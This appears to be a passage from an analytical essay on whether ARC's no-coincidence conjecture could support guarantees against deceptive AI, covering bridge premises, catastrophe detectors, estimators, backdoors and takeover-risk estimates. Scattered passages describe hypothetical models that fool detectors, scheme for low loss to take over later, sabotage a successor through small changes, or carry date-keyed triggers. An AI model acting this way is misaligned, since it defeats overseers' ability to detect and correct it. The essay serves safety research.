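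ARC has mostly put the method aside while it works on explaining low loss, and Winer lists the method as optional in the overall plan. Without the method, the plan depends on a catastrophe detector that the model can't fool.

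## Which further premises would a guarantee need?

Even with the most satisfying proof of the no-coincidence conjecture, one with an explicit checker and no loophole, a developer would have to establish several other claims to guarantee that a model won't behave deceptively. The table lists eight of these bridge premises, plus a ninth for a guarantee that also covers the model's motives.

"Supported" means experiments or partial proofs back the premise in simpler cases. "Conjectured" means somebody has stated the premise, at least roughly, and thinks it may be true. "Not yet stated" means nobody appears to have turned the hope into a definite mathematical claim.

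| Premise | Status | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The result extends from property P in reversible circuits to the behaviour of trained networks. | Conjectured. Precise versions concern random networks, and broader ones rely on the undefined word "mechanistic". | The theorem is true but has no bearing on any model that people use. |
| 2. Accepted strings describe real structure. | Not yet stated, because "structure" has no definition. | The checker accepts every trained network, safe or unsafe. |
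| 3. Somebody has a checker or estimator that works on trained networks. | Supported for random networks and a few tiny trained ones. | Explanations exist, but no program can use them. |
| 4. Developers can find the explanations at an affordable cost. | Conjectured, in the train-and-explain version of the matching sampling principle. | Nobody finds the explanation, or finding it costs far more than training. |
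| 5. The method handles real data. | Supported in toy examples. Not yet stated in general. | The bound holds for bell-curve inputs but not for users' requests. |
| 6. The developer has specified harmful behaviour correctly. | Not yet stated. | The bound limits the wrong thing. |
| 7. Explanations predict or flag deception outside training. | Prediction is conjectured. Flagging is not yet stated. | The explanation accounts for good behaviour but omits the conditions under which it ends. |
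| 8. The result survives training against it, and holds for rare inputs and changed deployment. | Not yet stated. | The model learns to look safe to the estimator, or fails in situations that an average hides. |
| 9. For a claim about motives: an algorithm can recognise a deceptive aim inside a network. | Not yet stated. | A model with a dangerous aim passes because it has not yet acted on it. |

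Nobody has proved any of the nine premises. The closest result is the theorem about estimating the average output of random networks, but ARC acknowledges that its methods rely on random initial weights.

### Why the count is arbitrary

The eighth row contains three separate claims and could be split into three rows. The first two rows could be merged into the claim that every trained network has an explanation of how it really works. Winer divides ARC's plan into five ingredients: estimators, a way to turn structure into advice, a way to handle real data, something to align the model to, and, optionally, anomaly detection. His estimators cover the first three rows. Christiano's division is coarser still, with one bet that explanations exist and another that finding them is tractable.

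How the premises are divided affects any estimate made by multiplying their probabilities. If eight independent premises each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all eight held would be 43%. If they were merged into four premises, also independent and each given a 90% chance, the result would be 66%, even though the combined claim is the same. A sensible estimate would use the probability of each premise given the ones before it, since a method that could explain any trained network would probably settle several rows together.

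Some premises also make each other harder to satisfy. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that a search for explanations has limited capacity. The search must reliably use some of that capacity to explain scheming, even when scheming does not affect the model's performance, without wasting it on everything else that does not affect performance. The explanation that uses the least capacity may therefore leave out the scheming.

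### Can a record of training be short?

ARC hopes to make explanations practical to find by recording structure as training creates it. That record must be short as well as available. Aaronson describes a question about this from Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC. Let x be everything that went into a training run, including the data and the random choices, and let f(x) be the finished model. The model is n bits long, and x is much longer, perhaps n² bits. Some properties of the model may depend only on f(x) but be easy to calculate only with access to x. Neyman asks whether x always has a digest that is easy to calculate, no longer than a fixed multiple of n, and as useful as x for calculating those properties.

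Aaronson proposed a possible counterexample. Let N be the product of two secret primes p and q, and let f(x) be the remainder when bˣ is divided by N, for a fixed number b. Anyone who has x can easily calculate the remainder of cˣ for any other number c. If c shares no factor with N, the answer depends only on the remainder when x is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1), so this remainder is a perfect digest. For N = 7 × 11 = 77, the divisor (p − 1)(q − 1) is 6 × 10 = 60. If x = 100, the digest is 40, and both 2¹⁰⁰ and 2⁴⁰ leave remainder 23 when divided by 77.

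But anyone who knows the divisor can also factor N, because N + 1 − (p − 1)(q − 1) equals p + q. In the example, 77 + 1 − 60 = 18 = 7 + 11. Aaronson sees no way to calculate this or any other digest that is short enough without factoring N. (He takes b to be a generator of all the numbers that share no factor with N. No single number generates them all when N is a product of two different odd primes, but it is enough for b to have the largest possible period.)

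In this example, the trainer has all the information and a short digest exists, but the trainer still seems unable to write it down. Although the example does not resemble gradient descent and would fail if the trainer had a quantum computer, it shows that watching all of training might not be enough.

ARC argues that short explanations should suffice because it would be an outrageous coincidence if a network had much more non-redundant structure than its parameters have room for. This argument itself appeals to Gowers's principle. It supports the existence of a short explanation, which Aaronson's example also has. ARC also wants explanations to be short so that each training step on the explanation takes no more compute than a step on the network.

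### Which inputs, and which harms?

ARC usually states its principle for uniformly random inputs. To handle structured inputs, it suggests treating a generative model as part of the network. For example, a generator could turn random bits into pictures of animals for a classifier to label. The combined network would then have random inputs, even though the classifier receives only pictures of animals.

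The resulting bound applies only to the requests the generator produces. If 1% of real requests are of kinds the generator never produces, the true failure rate could exceed the calculated one by up to a percentage point. To support a bound of one in a million, the generator would have to match real use to within about one part in a million, unless the developer had reason to think the missing requests were harmless. The hypothetical trigger model, which gives harmful answers about documents dated 2032 or later, would pass any check based on a generator that never writes such dates.

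A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's conjecture gave a more ordinary example, in which some young people come to treat an AI as a mentor and it validates their questionable ideas when they need somebody to push back. The commenter thought this would be hard to extrapolate from any dataset, though it is fairly obvious to people who meet such users.

The same commenter suspected that no single output would be catastrophic, and that a model would either consistently avoid harm or do harm so steadily that nobody could attribute the damage to one output. A detector that evaluates outputs separately would then have nothing to detect. Winer wants the estimate of catastrophe to include indirect risks, such as a model sabotaging the training of its successor. If the sabotage consists of 10,000 small changes to the successor's code, each defensible on its own, the detector has to evaluate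 the whole series. Winer would accept a very slow and impractical scoring function as a specification, as long as it is mathematically well defined and scores outputs or states of the world.

Even a well-defined score may track the wrong thing. Another commenter on *Returning to ARC* noted that a mechanism labelled "diamond" could respond to diamonds, to pictures of diamonds, or to the habits of the people who labelled the training data. In the commenter's small experiment, a probe (a simple classifier that reads a network's activations) recovered a label well when the test questions were worded one way, but its accuracy fell almost to chance on other wordings with similar meanings. The comment gives no figures, so this is only an illustration, but a probe for harm could fail in the same way.

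### Training against an estimate

A developer who only wants to measure a model's failure rate can use an estimator that is accurate on average. ARC also wants to train the model to lower the estimate, which favours models whose failure rate the estimator underestimates.

Suppose a developer trains 1,000 candidate models, each of which fails once in 1,000 uses. The estimator is correct for 99% of such models and reports zero for the rest. Its average squared error is only about 10⁻⁸. But if the developer keeps the model with the lowest estimate, there is a 99.996% chance that the estimate is wrong.

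The wording of the train-and-explain version partly covers this case. The estimator G is fixed before the training algorithm T, so T may be a procedure that consults G and keeps whatever scores well. There must still be an explaining algorithm E that makes G accurate, on average, for the models T produces. In the example, E would have to record that the developer selected for low estimates. However, the estimates T uses during training depend on earlier explanations, which may not account for the selection, so the developer would need a fresh explanation of the whole procedure. If the final estimate was bad and the developer started again, the restart would become part of the procedure too.

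A commenter asked Christiano why a model that learns to game behavioural tests would not learn to game explanations as well. He answered that a score based on behaviour cannot depend on what a model would do outside training, whereas a score based on mechanisms can penalise thinking that would lead to bad behaviour there. He would look for flaws in any proposed algorithm by imagining opponents, such as a schemer that wants a low loss so that it can take over later. This approach is sensible, but ARC does not yet have a complete algorithm to examine.

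Other commenters asked whether the plan would work for models that keep learning after release, or for groups of agents that interact over long periods, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Further learning changes the weights, so an explanation written during training would go out of date. Groups are difficult because the agents supply each other's inputs, so a message that a user would almost never send to a single model might be common among a thousand copies writing to one another.

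An estimate is also not an upper bound. Suppose a model fails about once in a million uses, so the variance of its output is about 10⁻⁶. The developer wants to be 99% sure that the estimate is within 10⁻⁶ of the true failure rate. Under the matching sampling principle, the probability of a larger error, over random training runs, is at most the average squared error divided by (10⁻⁶)². Getting this bound down to 1% requires an average squared error of 10⁻¹⁴, which takes as much computation as 100 million runs of the model.

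Ordinary sampling with the same budget would do considerably better, recording about 100 failures and estimating the rate to within roughly 10%. The principle controls only an average, which gives weak bounds on individual cases. So for inputs that developers can sample, the principle alone guarantees nothing that testing could not.

### Routes that avoid some premises

The simplest version of ARC's plan leaves out anomaly detection and relies on estimating how often a catastrophe detector would fire. This avoids having to define the "usual reason" for good behaviour, but it makes the sixth premise more important, because the model must not be able to fool the detector. The approach has some experimental support. Hilton reports that in ARC's work on low probability estimation, white-box methods, which use a network's internals, beat naive sampling.

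A proof of the conjecture is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a guarantee. The conjecture concerns every circuit with property P, however contrived, but a developer needs to explain only the model at hand. Even if the conjecture were false, a method might explain every network that people actually train, just as satisfiability solvers cope with industrial formulas.

With this route, it is hard to know whether the method works. Researchers can compare its estimates with random sampling when failures are common enough, as ARC did with small random networks, but they cannot do this for a failure rate of 10⁻¹² in a large model. A theorem about trained networks would give people a reason to trust estimates in that range. The no-coincidence conjecture would not, because its soundness condition covers only random circuits, and an altered checker can satisfy that condition while accepting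 every network.

Claims of success on actual networks need careful checking for the same reason. In a comment on *Returning to ARC*, one reader claims to have calculated the accuracy of the 432-parameter network that ARC has not managed to explain. The claimed figure, 0.953019, matches the result of random sampling to all six digits. An independent calculation should not agree so well, because sampling even ten million random inputs gives the accuracy only to within about 0.00007. The method may be sorting the sampled errors into categories instead of predicting how many there will be. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the code is private.

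Formal proofs about particular networks do not need the second premise, because their bounds hold even if the explanation is wrong. They still need a specification of harm and a description of the inputs. So far, this method has worked only on small networks.

Some researchers would prefer explanations that people can read. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports on an essay by Nick Cammarata of the AI start-up Goodfire. In 2023, he had interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using newer AI tools, he now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. This approach needs no theorem about coincidences. But Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that it can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that recognises pointed objects might be part of a takeover plan when it fires together with one that represents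 socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and far more combinations of three or more.

Researchers could test the remaining premises on chess programs. The rules of chess define winning exactly, so the specification is not in dispute, and Christiano notes that chess avoids some of the problems of an unknown input distribution. He still expects explaining a chess program to be about as hard as explaining a language model. The explanation should predict how often one program beats another from a given position, using less computation than playing out the games, and should help find positions that violate the assumptions on which a program's play depends. Success would be strong evidence that networks can be explained with a feasible amount of computation, but it would not resolve the problems specific to the real world.

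A safe outcome may not require this kind of guarantee. Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives, and he presents ARC's work as a backup plan for that case. Otherwise, existing methods could work in principle, though he thinks developers might still apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover.

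### What would a cryptographer ask for?

Cryptographers often prove that a scheme is secure against any attack within an opponent's means, and a developer wants roughly the same guarantee against a deceptive model. The security proof for Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme, for example, relies on the quadratic residuosity assumption.

The receiver chooses two secret primes and publishes their product N, along with a number y that has Jacobi symbol +1 but is not a square modulo N. To send the bit 0, the sender squares a random number modulo N. To send a 1, the sender also multiplies the result by y. With N = 77 and y = 6, squaring 2 gives 4, which encrypts 0, and 4 × 6 = 24 encrypts 1. The receiver knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and that no square leaves remainder 3 on division by 7. Since 24 leaves remainder 3, it encrypts a 1.

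The security proof first defines the attacker as any polynomial-time algorithm that knows N and y and sees the encrypted bit. The attacker breaks the scheme if it guesses the bit correctly noticeably more than half the time. The proof then gives a reduction, a procedure that turns any successful attack into a solution to a problem that people believe is hard. To test whether a number a with the symbol +1 is a square, one gives a to the attacker as if it were an encrypted bit. A guess of 0 indicates a square. (One also needs a suitable y, and can test random candidates by encrypting known bits with them and seeing whether the attacker can decode the results.) Anyone who trusts the assumption therefore has good reason to trust the scheme against this kind of attack.

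For deceptive models, nobody has settled who the adversary is. It could be the finished model, the training process that produced it, or a person who planted a trigger. A definition would also have to state how much computation the adversary has and whether it knows the estimator. Precise definitions are possible for some cases, such as the formal notion of backdoors that the Alignment Research Center studied in its paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*.

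Defining what it means for a model to break the guarantee is harder. Aaronson met this problem when OpenAI recruited him to work on debate, a proposal for using arguments between AI systems to help a weak judge reach the truth. Complexity theory has theorems about how a weak verifier can check the claims of a powerful but untrustworthy prover, but they all require a mathematical statement to check. Aaronson asks how anybody could formalise the claim that an AI will be nice and do what he wants: "Isn't that, like, 90% of the problem?" A workable substitute is to say that a model breaks the guarantee if a catastrophe detector would fire more often than the bound allows. This definition is exact, but it tracks real catastrophes only as well as the detector does.

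Neither Winer's account of ARC's agenda nor ARC's statement of the matching sampling principle proposes a reduction. Such a reduction would take any network that behaves worse than its estimate and construct from it a reversible circuit that has property P for no explicable reason. If the conjecture were a theorem, no such circuit could exist, so no network could behave worse than its estimate.

An estimate always depends on a particular explanation. If the estimate is wrong, that shows only that the explanation was inadequate, and a better one may exist. Winer's example is an estimate of what fraction of the numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. One can guess a half and treat different numbers as unrelated. Winer concedes that the resulting estimator could perform terribly if this assumption is false, but argues that a further argument could then correct it. A security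 proof rules out the bad outcome in advance. Under Winer's principle, an error will have an explanation, but that is of little use to a developer who learns of the error from a catastrophe.

Cryptographic reductions exist for the opposite purpose, to show that some hidden behaviour is undetectable. Aaronson reports that Goldwasser and colleagues argued in 2022 that, for certain classes of model, anyone who could detect a planted backdoor could solve problems that cryptographers believe are hard. Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa have since pointed out technical issues with that work, and Aaronson thinks the situation needs clarifying. He also notes that an undetectable backdoor may still be removable. A model could add a wrapper that overwrites any output resembling a response to the trigger, without finding the trigger itself. Developers might likewise be able to remove behaviour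 that they cannot find.

### How much would a proof change the odds?

Christiano gives ARC a 10% chance of achieving all three of its goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete: finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, applying the methods to models trained on real-world data, and answering questions about behaviour that sampling cannot answer. A guarantee would also need a correct specification of harm, which these goals do not include, so the 10% is not the probability of a guarantee. He expects success to greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but not to eliminate it.

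If the "very likely" of his first bet, that explanations exist, again means 90%, which is an assumption, then

10% = 90% × 11.1%,

where 11.1% is the chance of achieving everything else if explanations do exist. Certainty about their existence would replace the 90% with 100% and raise the total from 10% to about 11%. Reading "very likely" as 95% gives 10.5%, and reading it as 80% gives 12.5%.

The effect on overall risk would be smaller still. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce takeover risk by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If that benefit grew in proportion to ARC's chance of success, certainty about existence would lower the risk to 19.56%.

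Most of the doubt concerns other premises. The second bet is that finding explanations is tractable. If it has the illustrative 45% chance used earlier, both bets succeed about 40% of the time. A total of 10% then implies about a 25% chance for everything else, including real data and finishing in time. If tractability were certain, the total would rise from 10% to 22%.

Someone who doubts that explanations exist should respond more strongly to a proof that they do. A sceptic who gives their existence a 30% chance, but otherwise agrees with Christiano, would go from 3.3% to 11%.

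Even these modest gains depend on the theorem establishing the whole of Christiano's first bet. It would cover only one property of one kind of circuit, and it would allow strings that do not describe structure. If it raised his confidence in the bet from 90% to 92%, for example, the total would rise only to 10.2%.

However, the calculation considers only whether the conjecture is proved, and the proof's methods might matter more. An explicit checker that recognised many kinds of structure could help ARC build estimators, or suggest how to search for explanations. If this raised the chance that everything else succeeds from 11.1% to 15%, the total would be about 14%, even with the first bet at 92%. A non-constructive proof would help much less in this way, and a proof that used a loophole would not help at all.
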